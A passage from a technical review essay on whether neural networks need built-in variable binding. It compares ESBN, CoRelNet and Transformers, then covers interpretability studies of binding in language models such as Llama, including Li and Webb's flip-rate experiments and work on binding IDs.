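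Altabaa and Lafferty repeated five of the games without TCN, which they considered a confounding factor. CoRelNet still scored between 94 and 99 per cent on hexominoes, but it fell to between 52 and 72 per cent on the striped squares, which look less like the training objects. Kerg and colleagues had recorded 84 to 95 per cent on the striped squares with TCN. The two teams trained their models for different lengths of time, so TCN may not account for the whole difference. On the striped squares, the Transformer without TCN did better than CoRelNet in four of the five games, scoring 99.3 per cent against 72.4 on "same", for example, and did about equally badly on row matching. A plain dot product therefore does not seem to be a dependable test of sameness when the objects look unfamiliar and nothing rescales their embeddings.

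### Whether the Transformer was a fair opponent

Webb and colleagues' Transformer was small, with one layer and eight attention heads, and started from random weights. They averaged the layer's outputs over all the images and passed the average to an MLP to get an answer.

Averaging can discard the information a rule depends on. In the stripped-down attention layer from earlier, the average output is 0.70 A + 0.30 B for both A B A and B A A, even though B A A follows the ABB pattern. The real model can tell them apart because it adds a position vector to each image and does further processing before the average. But it has to learn to use the position vectors and the extra processing, while CoRelNet's flattened list keeps the positions separate from the start.

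Webb and colleagues did make some effort to help the Transformer perform well. They tried versions with one, two and three layers and reported the one-layer version, which generalised best. They also trained it for longer than ESBN on identity rules so that it would fit its training problems, which all the models eventually did. The failures on new characters were therefore failures to generalise, and more training on the same problems would probably not have helped.

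The comparison is a reasonable test of whether a small network without earlier training can learn a rule from a few characters, but it is a poor guide to Transformers in general. ESBN began with a way to compare images, while the Transformer had to learn one from as few as two characters. A pretrained Transformer may already have learned one. Depth could also matter more on richer data than on a few hundred problems, where extra layers mostly add ways to memorise.

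The size of the Transformer's deficit also depends on who trained it. Carzaniga and colleagues reran the baseline and called their results consistent with the original. But with 95 characters withheld, their Transformer scored 32.8 per cent on identity rules, about half the 67.1 per cent that Webb and colleagues had reported. On distribution-of-three it scored exactly 25 per cent, which is chance. Carzaniga and colleagues report a learning rate a tenth of the one Webb and colleagues used for models with TCN, which might explain part of the difference. Both teams found that ESBN was far ahead.

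Row matching raises a similar doubt. Both Kerg and colleagues and Altabaa and Lafferty used a one-layer Transformer with averaged outputs, and one round of attention gives a model little basis for comparing two patterns of relations. With longer training but no TCN, this Transformer reached only 62.7 per cent on hexominoes. Altabaa and Lafferty later tested their relational heads on these same picture puzzles against several standard Transformers, which varied in width and number of heads and were each trained until they stopped improving. All the standard Transformers still needed more data, especially on the harder games. Transformers are therefore less data-efficient even in a fairer comparison, but that is a weaker criticism than saying they cannot learn the rule.

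### Replacing the controller with a position code

Carzaniga and colleagues showed what ESBN's controller contributes by replacing its LSTM with an MLP and a set of position vectors. For the position vectors, they tried random vectors, the wave-based code from the original Transformer, and a code in which the vectors for successive positions are equally spaced. All three worked about equally well.

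Without any position code, the MLP version still scored about 99 per cent or more on the other three tasks, even with the most characters withheld. On identity rules, it scored 66.3 per cent with 95 characters withheld and 66.7 with none withheld, so withholding characters made almost no difference. We would expect a score of two-thirds from a network that can detect a match but not its position. It would recognise AAA every time and guess between ABA and ABB, so it would get the AAA third of the problems right, plus half of the rest.

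The variant also depends less on TCN. With 95 characters withheld and no TCN, the original ESBN scored 51.0 per cent on match-to-sample and 62.0 on distribution-of-three, while the MLP version, which also used cosine similarity, scored 90.0 and 84.4. The MLP version did worse than the original on identity rules, with 79.8 per cent against 95.2, and stayed near chance on same/different when trained on only two characters. Given all 100 characters on same/different, however, it reached 100 per cent without TCN, which the original never did. Carzaniga and colleagues conclude that TCN helps by limiting how freely the network can fit its training data, and that other constraints might work as well.

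### Whether a table of similarities is a form of binding

A defender of binding can argue that CoRelNet still uses it. The review by Webb and colleagues describes CoRelNet as a parallel version of ESBN. ESBN computes one row of the similarity matrix each time it compares a new image with its memory, whereas CoRelNet computes all the rows together. Segert and Cohen likewise treat CoRelNet as an abstraction of ESBN that makes the bottleneck simpler and more explicit.

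On this view, the third row of the matrix is a symbol for "third item". Its place in the list stays the same whichever image fills it, and the order in which the images arrive binds each one to its row. This fits the definition of binding as linking a symbol to the item that fills it. Carzaniga and colleagues' results support this view, since even a random vector can mark a position, and without such a marker the network cannot solve identity rules.

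The argument is sound, but it also applies to the Transformer, which weakens the original claim. A Transformer also marks each item with its position and computes a table of similarities between positions. If this is enough to count as binding, the Transformer has built-in binding too, and binding cannot explain why it fails where ESBN succeeds. We would have to look instead at the two differences that Kerg and colleagues tested. The Transformer has to learn how to compare items, and it mixes the results with the items' content.

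CoRelNet's binding is also weaker than what Marcus asked for. It has no indirection, meaning that it never uses a symbol to retrieve an item. Sinha and colleagues' first version of ESBN could do so, but CoRelNet can only choose among fixed answers. Its symbols are positions in a list that its designers laid out, so they do not emerge in training. The list also has a fixed length. A problem with nine images gives 81 scores and one with ten gives 100, so an MLP trained on the first cannot process the second. ESBN's memory can grow one row at a time, and a program that binds variables can put the same value in a different variable as needed.

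These differences might matter on tasks that require a network to retrieve items, reassign symbols or handle problems of varying length, but the four ESBN tasks require none of this. On these four tasks, the evidence suggests that ESBN succeeds mainly because of its ready-made comparison, and that it also needs a record of position, which a Transformer has too. Keeping the items' features out of the decision also helps when training includes only a few characters.

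One experiment suggests that CoRelNet's rigid layout can be an advantage. Kerg and colleagues showed the models four images in the order shape, colour, shape, colour, and asked whether the two shapes were the same. CoRelNet stayed nearly perfect on new shapes even after training on only two, while ESBN and the Transformer got worse as the number of training shapes fell. CoRelNet's MLP has a separate weight for each entry in the matrix, so it can learn to ignore every entry that involves a colour.

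### The cost of a ready-made comparison

The built-in test compares whole embeddings, which suits a task where "same" means an identical picture. When Kerg and colleagues gave each character a background colour irrelevant to the answer, the random encoder was no longer good enough. Two copies of a character on different backgrounds had different embeddings, so the dot product treated them as different. Training the encoder did not fully solve the problem, because it had to ignore colour even on characters that were not in the training data. ESBN and CoRelNet often also needed a strong penalty on the size of the embeddings' entries, which pushes the network to drop unneeded features.

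The colour/shape game shows a second drawback. CoRelNet scored 47.2 per cent and CoRelNet-T 49.6, while the Transformer scored 89.1. With one similarity score per pair, a network can tell when two objects match completely, but not whether a mismatch is in colour or in shape. If the four answers are equally common, recognising complete matches and guessing among the other three gives 50 per cent, close to both scores. The game still depends only on relations, since the answer is whether the colours match and whether the shapes match. CoRelNet lacks a separate comparison for each attribute, which several attention heads can supply.

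Order is a third difficulty for a symmetric score, as CoRelNet's failure to rank random vectors showed. CoRelNet still scored 99.2 per cent on the left-of game, probably because its matrix also contains each item's score with itself, which is the squared length of the item's embedding and can vary with brightness. If so, CoRelNet solved the game with some information about the objects' own features that the bottleneck had let through.

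Webb and colleagues suggested in their ESBN paper that strictly separating features from rules might limit what the network can learn. They proposed encouraging the separation with a training penalty instead of enforcing it in the architecture. Kerg and colleagues proposed making features and relations compete for influence on the answer, with a tighter limit on the features.

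## What happens when architecture and training data are varied separately

Most comparisons between ESBN and other networks cannot separate the effect of the architecture from that of the data, because training on fewer characters usually also means training on fewer problems, and ESBN differs from the other networks in several ways at once. Li and Taylor Webb, the first author of the ESBN paper, tried to separate the two effects by training networks from scratch on an ABA/ABB task, changing first the data and then the architecture. They concluded that varied data is the main cause of symbol-like mechanisms and that the architecture matters little.

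### How the Transformers solved the task

Each problem consists of five tokens. The first three are an example of the rule, the last two begin a new sequence, and the network has to supply the sixth token. After "cat dog cat pen cup", the answer is "pen", because the example follows ABA. After "cat dog dog pen cup", it is "cup". The four different tokens in a problem are drawn at random from the whole vocabulary, so the rule can't be identified from any single token.

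Li and Webb used the GPT-2 Small architecture, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each and about 94 million parameters for a 10,000-token vocabulary. They trained the models from random weights on this task alone.

The trained Transformer solved the problems in two steps. First, three attention heads in the first layer attended from the third token to the earlier token that matched it. Their output depended on the rule but hardly on the particular tokens. Li and Webb call these symbol abstraction heads and regard them as a learned version of the Abstractor. To confirm that the heads mattered, they copied the heads' output from a problem with one rule into a problem with the other and checked whether the answer changed. Both problems ended in the same token, as in "cat dog dog" and "dog cat dog", so any change had to come from the rule and not from the token.

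The second step took place at the last position, where the early layers kept the two new tokens apart by role, A or B. The later layers then rotated this internal state, depending on the rule, so that the output layer could use the correct token. Li and Webb checked this with simple classifiers trained on one rule and tested on the other. In the first five layers, the classifiers always identified the token in role A, whichever rule applied. From the eighth layer on, they identified the correct answer instead.

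### Measuring the mechanism

The study's main measure is the flip rate. To compute it, Li and Webb averaged the model's internal state at the third token over 1,000 ABA problems and, separately, over 1,000 ABB problems. They did this at each layer, which gave two role vectors per layer, e_ABA and e_ABB.

Both sets of problems used the same tokens. For the pair "cat" and "dog", the ABA set contained "cat dog cat" and "dog cat dog", and the ABB set contained "cat dog dog" and "dog cat cat". The third token was "cat" once and "dog" once in each set, so subtracting one set's average from the other's canceled the effect of the tokens and left only the effect of the rule.

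Li and Webb then took new ABA problems and changed the state z at the third token, in every layer at once:

z′ = z − e_ABA + e_ABB

For ABB problems, the procedure was reversed. The tokens stayed the same. An answer had flipped if, for example, the model now answered "cup" instead of "pen" to "cat dog cat pen cup". The flip rate is the share of 400 test problems on which the answer flipped.

A high flip rate means the model encodes the rule the same way for all tokens and uses that encoding to answer. A low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may not have learned the task, or may encode the rule differently for each group of tokens.

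Even a high rate does not prove that the code is a symbol. The third token plays role A exactly when the rule is ABA, so the vector could represent "this token is an A" or only "the first and third tokens match". A network that recorded only the match, as CoRelNet does, could also score 100 per cent.

### Changing the training data

Li and Webb first changed the size of the vocabulary, always training on 2 million different problems. The middle columns of the table follow from the design, because V tokens allow 2V(V − 1) possible three-token examples.

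| Tokens in the vocabulary | Possible examples of the rules | Average number of times each occurs in training | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 4,900 | 408 | 0% |
| 100 | 19,800 | 101 | 5% |
| 500 | 499,000 | 4 | near 100% |
| 10,000 | about 200 million | 0.01 | near 100% |

The middle columns suggest why the flip rate jumps between 100 and 500 tokens. With 50 tokens, a large model can memorise which rule each of the 4,900 examples follows. It will then solve new test problems without a general way to tell whether two tokens match, because each problem starts with a familiar example. With 500 tokens, there are half a million examples to memorise. Li and Webb attribute the small-vocabulary models' solution to simple statistics about individual tokens, but individual tokens carried no information about the rule in this experiment, so memorised combinations seem more likely.

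The next experiment kept the vocabulary at 10,000 tokens and varied the number of training problems. The flip rate was near 0 with 200 problems and reached 100 per cent from 100,000 on. Models trained on few problems learned their training set but failed on the test, so their low flip rate reflects a failure to learn the rule at all. Varying the number of problems also changed how many tokens the models had seen. Two hundred problems can contain at most 800 different tokens, so more than 90 per cent of the vocabulary never appeared in training, although the test problems drew on all of it. With 100,000 problems, each token appeared in about 40.

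In the third experiment, Li and Webb tied tokens to roles. At full bias, half of the tokens appeared only as A and the other half only as B, so a model could identify the rule from the third token alone. The flip rate fell from 98 per cent without bias to near 0 at full bias, although the models still solved ordinary test problems almost perfectly. These flip rates are hard to compare with those in the other experiments because Li and Webb measured them on problems with the roles reversed.

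The reversed problems also tested accuracy under role reversal. Models with a 100-token vocabulary passed when training had no bias and failed at full bias. Models with a larger vocabulary passed at every level of bias, even though they could have used the same shortcut. The shortcut requires a model to learn each token's role separately, which is probably harder than comparing tokens when there are thousands of them.

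Finally, Li and Webb changed the number of rules in models with 100 tokens. The flip rate was 5 per cent with two rules and 95 per cent with ten. But the ten rules were also longer, with patterns such as ABABA and ABCBB, which raised the number of possible examples from 19,800 to about 3 million. The flip rate may again have risen because memorising became harder, not because there were more rules.

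### Late development and the size of the model

Except for any measured later in training, these flip rates come from when a model first reached 95 per cent accuracy. When Li and Webb kept training the models with 50 or 100 tokens, the flip rate eventually rose sharply, a kind of late change called grokking. A model can therefore give the right answers long before it has a general code for the rule, and an experiment that stops when accuracy levels off will miss the change.

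Model size also affected the flip rate. With 50 tokens, the standard 12-layer model had a flip rate of 0 when its accuracy converged, and the rate rose only after about 6.5 times as many steps. A model with two layers, two heads and about half a million parameters had a flip rate of 96 per cent when its accuracy converged, though it needed more steps to reach that point than the large model needed to solve the task. Li and Webb suggest that the small model lacked the capacity for the statistical solution.

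This result qualifies their conclusion about architecture. The two models were trained on the same kind of data, and size alone changed the flip rate at convergence from 0 to 96 per cent. The result also fits the earlier finding that the one-layer Transformer generalised better than deeper ones in the ESBN experiments, where the training sets were small enough to memorise.

### Changing the architecture

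For the main architecture comparison, Li and Webb used 10,000 tokens and 5 million different training problems. They removed, one at a time, three features of the Transformer that might help it develop symbols. They also trained an MLP, which has no attention.

| Network | Change | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Standard Transformer | None | 100% |
| Separate weights by position | The MLP in each layer has different weights for each position | 100% |
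| Shared query, key and value | One matrix produces all three | 100% |
| MLP attention | A small learned network scores each pair of tokens, replacing the dot product | about 90% |
| Plain MLP | No attention | 100% |

Using one matrix for queries, keys and values was meant to remove the separation between matching and retrieving, because that separation might encourage indirection. But it also made the comparison between queries and keys symmetric. Kerg and colleagues had found that networks trained on a few characters generalised better with a symmetric comparison, so the change may have removed one useful bias from the Transformer and added another.

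Replacing the dot product is a better test of whether a network needs a built-in comparison operation. The version without it still averaged about 90 per cent, though its results varied more between runs than those of the other versions. A dot product is therefore not necessary for this task when data is plentiful, but it may make learning more reliable.

The plain MLP had four main blocks and about 17 million parameters, and it received the embeddings of all the tokens as one long vector. Because an MLP keeps no separate state for each token, Li and Webb had to add the role vector to its whole internal state. All five runs reached a flip rate of 100 per cent. This result shows that the MLP had a general code for the rule, but Li and Webb do not establish how it computes that code.

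The MLP took about 40,000 training steps to reach its best accuracy, while the Transformer took about 20,000. At 24 problems per step, that is roughly 960,000 problems for the MLP and 480,000 for the Transformer. Li and Webb call this a modest advantage in training efficiency for the Transformer.

### Binding entities to attributes

The second task tests binding more directly. A problem such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob" names two entities, each followed by an attribute, and then repeats one of the entities. The answer is that entity's attribute, "tall". The actual experiments used arbitrary tokens and new pairings in each problem, so a network could not learn the pairings in advance.

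A network can solve this by giving the members of each pair a common label, such as "pair 1" or "pair 2", then looking up the label of the repeated entity and retrieving the attribute with the same label. To test for such labels, Li and Webb swapped the average internal state for "pair 1" with that for "pair 2" at the last token and counted how often the model gave the other attribute. Such a label is closer to a symbol than the rule code in the first task, because it has to lead back to a particular item.

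The flip rate was 23 per cent with a vocabulary of five tokens and close to 100 per cent with every larger one. Five tokens allow at most 800 problems, few enough to memorise. Tying tokens to the role of entity or attribute lowered the rate from 100 to 44 per cent. The Transformer and an MLP with eight blocks both reached 100 per cent, so neither attention nor a separate memory is needed for this form of learned binding.

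### What the comparison leaves out

Li and Webb did not test a network with built-in binding, such as ESBN, the Abstractor or CoRelNet. Their study can therefore show that general-purpose networks develop symbol-like codes, but not whether a specialised network would do so with less data.

This study also used far more data than the ESBN experiments. With five characters, most of Webb and colleagues' tasks allowed a few hundred problems or fewer. The identity-rules task, which is the most similar to Li and Webb's first task, allowed 7,200. Li and Webb's architecture comparison used 2,000 times as many items and about 700 times as many problems as the identity-rules task.

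With so much data, almost every network reached a flip rate of 100 per cent, so the results cannot show which design can learn from less data. Li and Webb also measured the flip rate at the end of training in this comparison, so a network that developed the code late would score as well as one that developed it early. Apart from the Transformer, only the plain MLP was trained in some of the conditions with less varied data. Its flip rate fell as role bias increased, much as the Transformer's did, and with 100 tokens its accuracy on reversed roles fell too.

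The two studies' results are consistent where their conditions are most similar. Li and Webb's large Transformer had no general code for the rule when it first solved the task with 50 tokens, and the harder settings in the ESBN experiments had 15 characters or fewer. ESBN also learned its tasks from at most 6,400 problems when all 100 characters were available. The tasks differ, so the comparison with the Transformer's 480,000 is rough, but the difference is what we would expect if built-in binding reduces the data needed. Li and Webb's results are strong evidence against the claim that binding must be built in, but not against the claim that building it in saves data.

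### Why the MLP result does not contradict the proof

The plain MLP's success does not contradict the proof by Boix-Adserà and colleagues that MLPs cannot apply rules to symbols that never appeared in training, however much data they have. Li and Webb's test problems were new, but their tokens came from the training vocabulary. In the architecture comparison, a typical token had already appeared in about 2,000 training problems.

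The same point limits what the study can show about generalisation. Its test of new combinations is demanding, since 10,000 tokens allow about 20 quadrillion problems, but unlike ESBN's test, it does not use symbols unseen in training. In the entity task, Li and Webb estimated the labels from half of the entities and tested them on the other half. This shows that the labels carry over between entities, but not that the model could handle an entity missing from its training.

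The MLPs also differ in design. The proof relies on separate input units for each position, so that C and D can be swapped in the second position only. Li and Webb's MLP instead looks up each token in the same table of learned vectors at every position. Swapping the vectors for C and D changes both positions and turns CC into DD, so the proof no longer shows that the network must treat "same" and "different" alike.

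A shared table can be enough for an MLP to handle unseen symbols. Tong and Pehlevan's MLPs generalised on the same/different task using random symbol vectors, which are equivalent to a table that stays fixed during training. *Relational reasoning and generalization using non-symbolic neural networks* (2020) likewise argues that the failures Marcus described are specific to certain ways of representing the input, not general to neural networks. Li and Webb's MLP might still struggle with new tokens, because it learns its table and uses the same vectors to produce its answers. Lazić and colleagues found that this setup makes the vectors of unused tokens collapse together in Transformers.

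### Earlier experiments on variety and architecture

An older study, *Learning to Perform Role-Filler Binding with Schematic Knowledge* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2019), varied the data and the architecture together and found that both mattered. It gave networks short stories about a coffee shop and asked questions such as who the poet was. To answer, the networks had to link each role in the story to the word that filled it. Each word was represented by a random vector, so its meaning gave no clue.

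When the training stories used only six possible words for each role, all four networks learned to answer questions about new stories that used the same words. All four scored 0 per cent on stories with new words, even after training on 55,448 stories, because they always answered with a word from training. Chen and colleagues then trained the networks on just 112 stories but gave every role a new random vector in each story. The two networks with an extra memory, a simplified Neural Turing Machine and one called Fast Weights, then answered every kind of question about new words. The LSTM, which had no extra memory, answered only the easiest kind, about a character who always appeared in the same place, and the basic recurrent network answered none.

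The successful networks had no built-in symbols, but the Neural Turing Machine learned to store the words for different roles in different parts of its memory and retrieve them. This learned binding carried over to unseen items. Chen and colleagues trained only small networks and do not rule out that a larger LSTM could learn the task. Their results still count against the view that data alone determines whether a network learns the task, because all four networks received the same varied data and only two learned the whole task.

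The two successful networks also passed a role-reversal test with 100 per cent accuracy. Each word was excluded from one of four roles during training, then appeared only in that role in the test. Li and Webb's full bias was stricter because it limited each token to a single role. None of Chen and colleagues' networks reliably handled stories whose parts came in a new order, so training on varied words did not teach them to handle new structures.

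Research on in-context learning, in which a model learns a task from examples in its input without changing its weights, reached a similar conclusion. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sequences of handwritten characters and their labels. In the test, they gave two new characters random labels, so a network could answer only by using the examples in its input.

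Transformers learned to use the examples when the training data contained many different characters, each rare, and the same character often appeared several times in a sequence. With fewer characters, they tended to memorise the labels instead. Recurrent networks with the same number of parameters did not learn to use the examples even with the best data, and Chan and colleagues concluded that architecture and data were both essential. Some of their Transformers also lost the ability as training went on, so longer training does not always favour the general solution, though it did in Li and Webb's small-vocabulary models.

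Tong and Pehlevan later showed that attention is not essential for in-context learning either. In their 2024 experiments, Transformers and MLPs both changed from memorising labels to using the examples in their input as the training data became more varied, but plain MLPs needed somewhat more variety. On a task that involved fitting a line to numerical examples, the plain MLP also failed to learn from its input when there were more than 26 examples, while the Transformer still did well.

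*Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2025) separates the variety of the data from its quantity more cleanly than any of these studies, though for images. The networks had to name two attributes of an object, such as colour and shape, in combinations absent from training. When each attribute had three values and each value appeared in only one combination, every colour always came with the same shape. Quadrupling the number of images still left accuracy 60 to 80 per cent lower on new combinations than on familiar ones. More images of the same combinations could not help much, because the network could still use colour to identify shape.

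Training on more combinations helped. Once training covered more than about three quarters of them, accuracy on the rest rose above 90 per cent for most of the image sets. These figures are optimistic because Uselis and colleagues, to give the networks the best chance, chose the best version of each one by its test score. Replacing their standard image network with a Transformer did not improve generalisation. These results concern recombining known attributes rather than learning abstract relational rules, but they support Li and Webb's emphasis on variety. They also show that a network may need to train on most of the possible combinations before it generalises well to the rest.

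## Whether pretrained Transformers bind variables

Li and Webb trained their networks on one artificial task at a time. A large language model instead learns to predict the next token across a huge range of text, and is not explicitly trained to bind symbols. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) looked for binding inside Llama-3.1 70B, Meta's openly available model with 70 billion parameters.

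Yang and colleagues gave Llama prompts containing two complete examples of a rule and the start of a third. One prompt contained "iac ^ ilege ^ iac", "ptest ^ yi ^ ptest" and "ks ^ ixe ^". The examples follow the ABA rule, so the right continuation was "ks". Under the ABB rule it would have been "ixe". The word fragments were picked at random so that the model could not rely on associations between them. Llama answered 95 per cent of 2,000 prompts correctly, while guessing between the last two fragments would give 50 per cent. The test did not cover unseen symbols, because every fragment came from the model's vocabulary and only the combinations were new.

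### From tokens to variables and back

Yang and colleagues found three groups of attention heads that act in sequence. The first group, in the early layers, is made up of symbol abstraction heads like those in Li and Webb's networks. At the second "iac", these heads attend to the first "iac" and retrieve mostly its position in the example, not its content, which marks the third token as an A.

Symbolic induction heads, in the middle layers, act at the end of the prompt, where the model produces the next token. They are named after the simpler induction head, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and predicts whatever followed it. Symbolic induction heads match places in the examples instead of tokens. They attend from the empty third place of the last example to the third places of the complete ones, find the mark A there, and predict A next.

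Retrieval heads in the late layers turn this prediction into a token. They locate the token that fills role A in the unfinished example, "ks", and copy it. CoRelNet could not perform this indirection from a symbol to an item.

The last step only works if the model has already linked "ks" to the symbol A. Yang and colleagues assumed, without testing this, that Llama does so with binding IDs, a mechanism found in earlier work.

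### Telling a variable from the token that fills it

A head that responds to "iac" might encode the token itself or its role. To tell these apart, Yang and colleagues copied a head's output from one prompt into another, as Li and Webb later did with their small models. In the table below, the receiving prompt is the ABA prompt above, whose answer is "ks".

| Test | Prompt that supplies the output | Its own answer | New answer if the head carries a variable | New answer if the head carries a token |
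|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variable test | ilege iac iac, yi ptest ptest, ixe ks | ks | ixe | ks |
| Token test | iac ilege iac, ptest yi ptest, ixe ks | ixe | ks | ixe |

In the variable test, the two prompts follow different rules but have the same answer, and their complete examples end in the same tokens, so a head that carries only tokens has nothing new to insert. A head that carries a variable inserts B in place of A, and the model should switch to "ixe". In the token test, both prompts follow ABA, so only a head that carries the token itself can change the answer.

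The score for each head is the change in the model's preference between the two answers. For example, if "ks" led "ixe" by 4 points before the insertion and "ixe" led by 1 point afterwards, the score would be 5.

The variable test identified heads in the early layers at the third token of each example and in the middle layers at the end of the prompt. The token test identified heads in the late layers, also at the end of the prompt. Only a small share of the model's 5,120 heads had scores too large to attribute to chance.

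Yang and colleagues also disabled heads, starting with the highest-scoring ones. For each of the three groups, the probability of the right answer quickly fell to zero. When they disabled low-scoring heads in the same layers, they had to remove nearly all of the model's heads to get the same effect. The model therefore depends on the high-scoring heads for this task.

The outputs of the symbol abstraction heads still contain some information about the tokens, however. Yang and colleagues compared these outputs across many prompts, and the pattern of similarities had a correlation of 0.56 with the pattern expected from pure variables and 0.24 with the one expected from pure tokens. But when they trained a simple decoder to read the rule from the outputs using one set of tokens, it was right more than 98 per cent of the time on a completely different set. Part of the output therefore represents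 the rule in the same way whatever the tokens are.

### Other models and other tasks

Yang and colleagues examined only Llama in the first version of their paper and added 12 more models in a later version. The nine models from the Llama-3.1, Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 families scored nearly 100 per cent when given ten examples, and all nine had the three kinds of head. The four sizes of GPT-2 did poorly, and Yang and colleagues found no robust evidence of symbol abstraction heads in them. GPT-2 learned to tell αβα from αββ in Boix-Adserà and colleagues' experiments, but only after further training on that task. The largest GPT-2 has 1.5 billion parameters and the smallest successful model has 2 billion, but the newer models also trained on far more text, so it is unclear from this comparison whether size or data made the difference.

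Yang and colleagues found the same three stages when the models solved analogies between letter strings and between words, such as "rich is to poor as fearful is to brave". Many of the heads that mattered for ABA and ABB also mattered for letter strings. Few of them mattered for word analogies, and in some comparisons heads that mattered more for one task mattered less for the other. The models therefore seem to use the same strategy on different tasks without one general-purpose set of heads for symbols.

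The circuit also seems to exist before a model can use it well. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit*, Wessel tracked the three stages in three model families as the number of examples in the prompt increased. The heads were already working when accuracy was still low, and the effect of individual heads grew up to eightfold between one example and ten. Inserting internal activity from prompts with more examples raised accuracy from 17 to 88 per cent on prompts with one example, and from 1 to 56 per cent on prompts with none. So a model that fails with few examples may already have the circuit but too little input to activate it strongly.

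### Binding IDs

In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) studied the binding step that Yang and colleagues assumed. They gave LLaMA 30B, an earlier Meta model, short passages that placed Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then asked where one of them lived. To answer, the model has to keep Alice with France and Bob with Thailand, although nothing in its training links these people to these countries.

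Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model matches pairs by label, as Li and Webb's networks did on their entity task. It adds a vector for the label, or binding ID, to both members of each pair:

activity at entity e = f_E(e) + b_E(k)

activity at attribute a = f_A(a) + b_A(k)

Here k is the number of the pair, f_E and f_A encode the content, and b_E and b_A encode the label.

If this is right, an experimenter can change who is paired with what without changing the content. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the difference between the labels of the first and second pairs by averaging over many passages, then used it to swap the labels. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the model still gave the original answer, corrected for its general preference for some answers.

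| Labels swapped | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Countries only | 0 | 3 |
| People only | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 97 | 99 |

Swapping one set of labels made the model match Alice with Thailand and Bob with France. Swapping both sets restored the original pairs, which is hard to explain unless the model compares the labels. Random vectors of the same kind had almost no effect.

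A binding ID is a label that does not depend on which items it pairs, so it fits the definition of a symbol well. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model from the LLaMA and Pythia families, and IDs taken from one task also worked in others. However, they found that in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism, which ties the answer directly to its entity.

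### Binding by position and its weaknesses

Their main experiments used only two pairs, and binding becomes less reliable with more. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh and colleagues (2025) studied nine models on ten binding tasks and found that they retrieve items in three ways. The positional mechanism finds an item by its place in the order, such as the second pair. The lexical mechanism finds the item paired with a particular word, such as "Bob". The reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the answer itself, which the model needs when the answer appears in the passage before the word used in the question. The positional mechanism works well for pairs near the beginning or end of a passage but is less precise in the middle, where models depend on the other two.

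Training data can influence which mechanism a Transformer uses. Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) noticed in *Seeing to Generalize* that models trained on both images and text often beat their text-only versions at finding facts in long passages. On one such task, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 76.0 per cent and the text-only Qwen3-8B scored 62.6 per cent.

To find out why, they trained a 12-layer Transformer on a small version of the problem. A text might describe a red circle and a green triangle, then state that the circle is item A and the triangle is item B. The model had to name the item that is red. It learned the task perfectly for up to eight objects, the most used in training, but its accuracy fell to 37.2 per cent with more than eight. Tests of its internal activity showed that it relied almost entirely on position.

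Buzeta and colleagues then continued training the same model on pictures of the shapes instead of descriptions, and later on a mixture of pictures and text. An object can appear anywhere in a picture, so its position in the token sequence does not reliably identify it. The model switched to matching by content, which Buzeta and colleagues call symbolic binding, and kept doing so after they reintroduced text. Its accuracy on longer texts rose to 69.5 per cent, although it had never trained on more than eight objects.

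Pictures also take up many tokens, so the gain might have come only from training on longer sequences. Buzeta and colleagues tested this by lengthening the texts with filler tokens that the model could not attend to. This alone raised the text-only model to 57.5 per cent, which accounts for much but not all of the gain. The resulting mechanism also varied with the image encoder and the random starting weights, so image training makes content-based binding more likely but doesn't guarantee it. In these experiments, the training data changed how the Transformer bound items, while its design stayed the same.

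### How a Transformer learns to bind

The studies of large models examine them after training. Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025), in *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, instead followed a small, 37.8-million-parameter Transformer as it learned to read 17-line programs. The first 16 lines each assigned a number or another variable to a variable, and the model had to give the value of the variable named in the last line. After "k=2", "j=k" and "w=j", for example, the value of w is 2. Finding the answer could take up to four steps, and the programs included other chains of assignments as distractions.

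Learning took place in three phases:

| Training steps | Accuracy | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answered with a number, but more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly gave the number on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | 99%, later above 99.9% | Followed the chain of variables |

The shortcut in the middle phase worked fairly well because the longer chains usually began near the top of the program. The model got more than half the problems right at that point without binding anything, so a test of accuracy alone would not have revealed the lack of binding.

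To trace the final method, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of a chain and copied parts of the model's internal activity on the altered program into its run on the original. Attention heads in successive layers carried the number along the chain from one assignment to the next. The model stored numbers and variable names in separate parts of its internal vectors. Swapping only the part for numbers changed the answer as expected in 92 per cent of cases, and swapping only the part for names did so in 87 per cent.

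The model kept its early shortcut. When the answer was on the first line, it still copied that number directly to the end, and it used the chain-following method mainly where the shortcut would fail. The explanation is also incomplete, because Wu and colleagues could not trace the number past the second step in four-step programs, even though the model answered them correctly. The experiment shows that a Transformer can learn to bind familiar names to new values, but it does not test new names, because all 26 variable names occurred in training.

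Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026), in *Assign and Add*, studied how variable binding combines with addition. Their Transformer had two layers with one attention head each. It received assignments such as "b=17", followed by a sum such as "b+19", and had to answer 36. Sums were taken modulo 59, so 42 + 19 gave 2.

Exoo and colleagues kept about 30 per cent of all possible pairs of numbers out of training, whether a pair appeared as plain numbers or through variables. The model still scored 99.4 per cent on those pairs. They also restricted training so that some variables appeared only as the first number in a sum and others only as the second. The model scored 99.6 per cent on sums that broke this restriction. This is a mild test of role reversal, because swapping two numbers does not change their sum.

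The model succeeded because it kept looking up variables separate from addition. Its attention heads found the number bound to each variable and passed it to a single MLP, which did the addition whether the numbers came from variables or appeared directly in the sum. When Exoo and colleagues isolated the addition part and tested it on every pair of numbers, it got 99.94 per cent right. What the model learned about adding plain numbers therefore carried over to variables. It learned addition before it learned to look up variables, and it needed varied data for both skills, including at least a quarter of all the pairs of numbers and about one sum with two variables for every five with none.

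### The dispute over analogies

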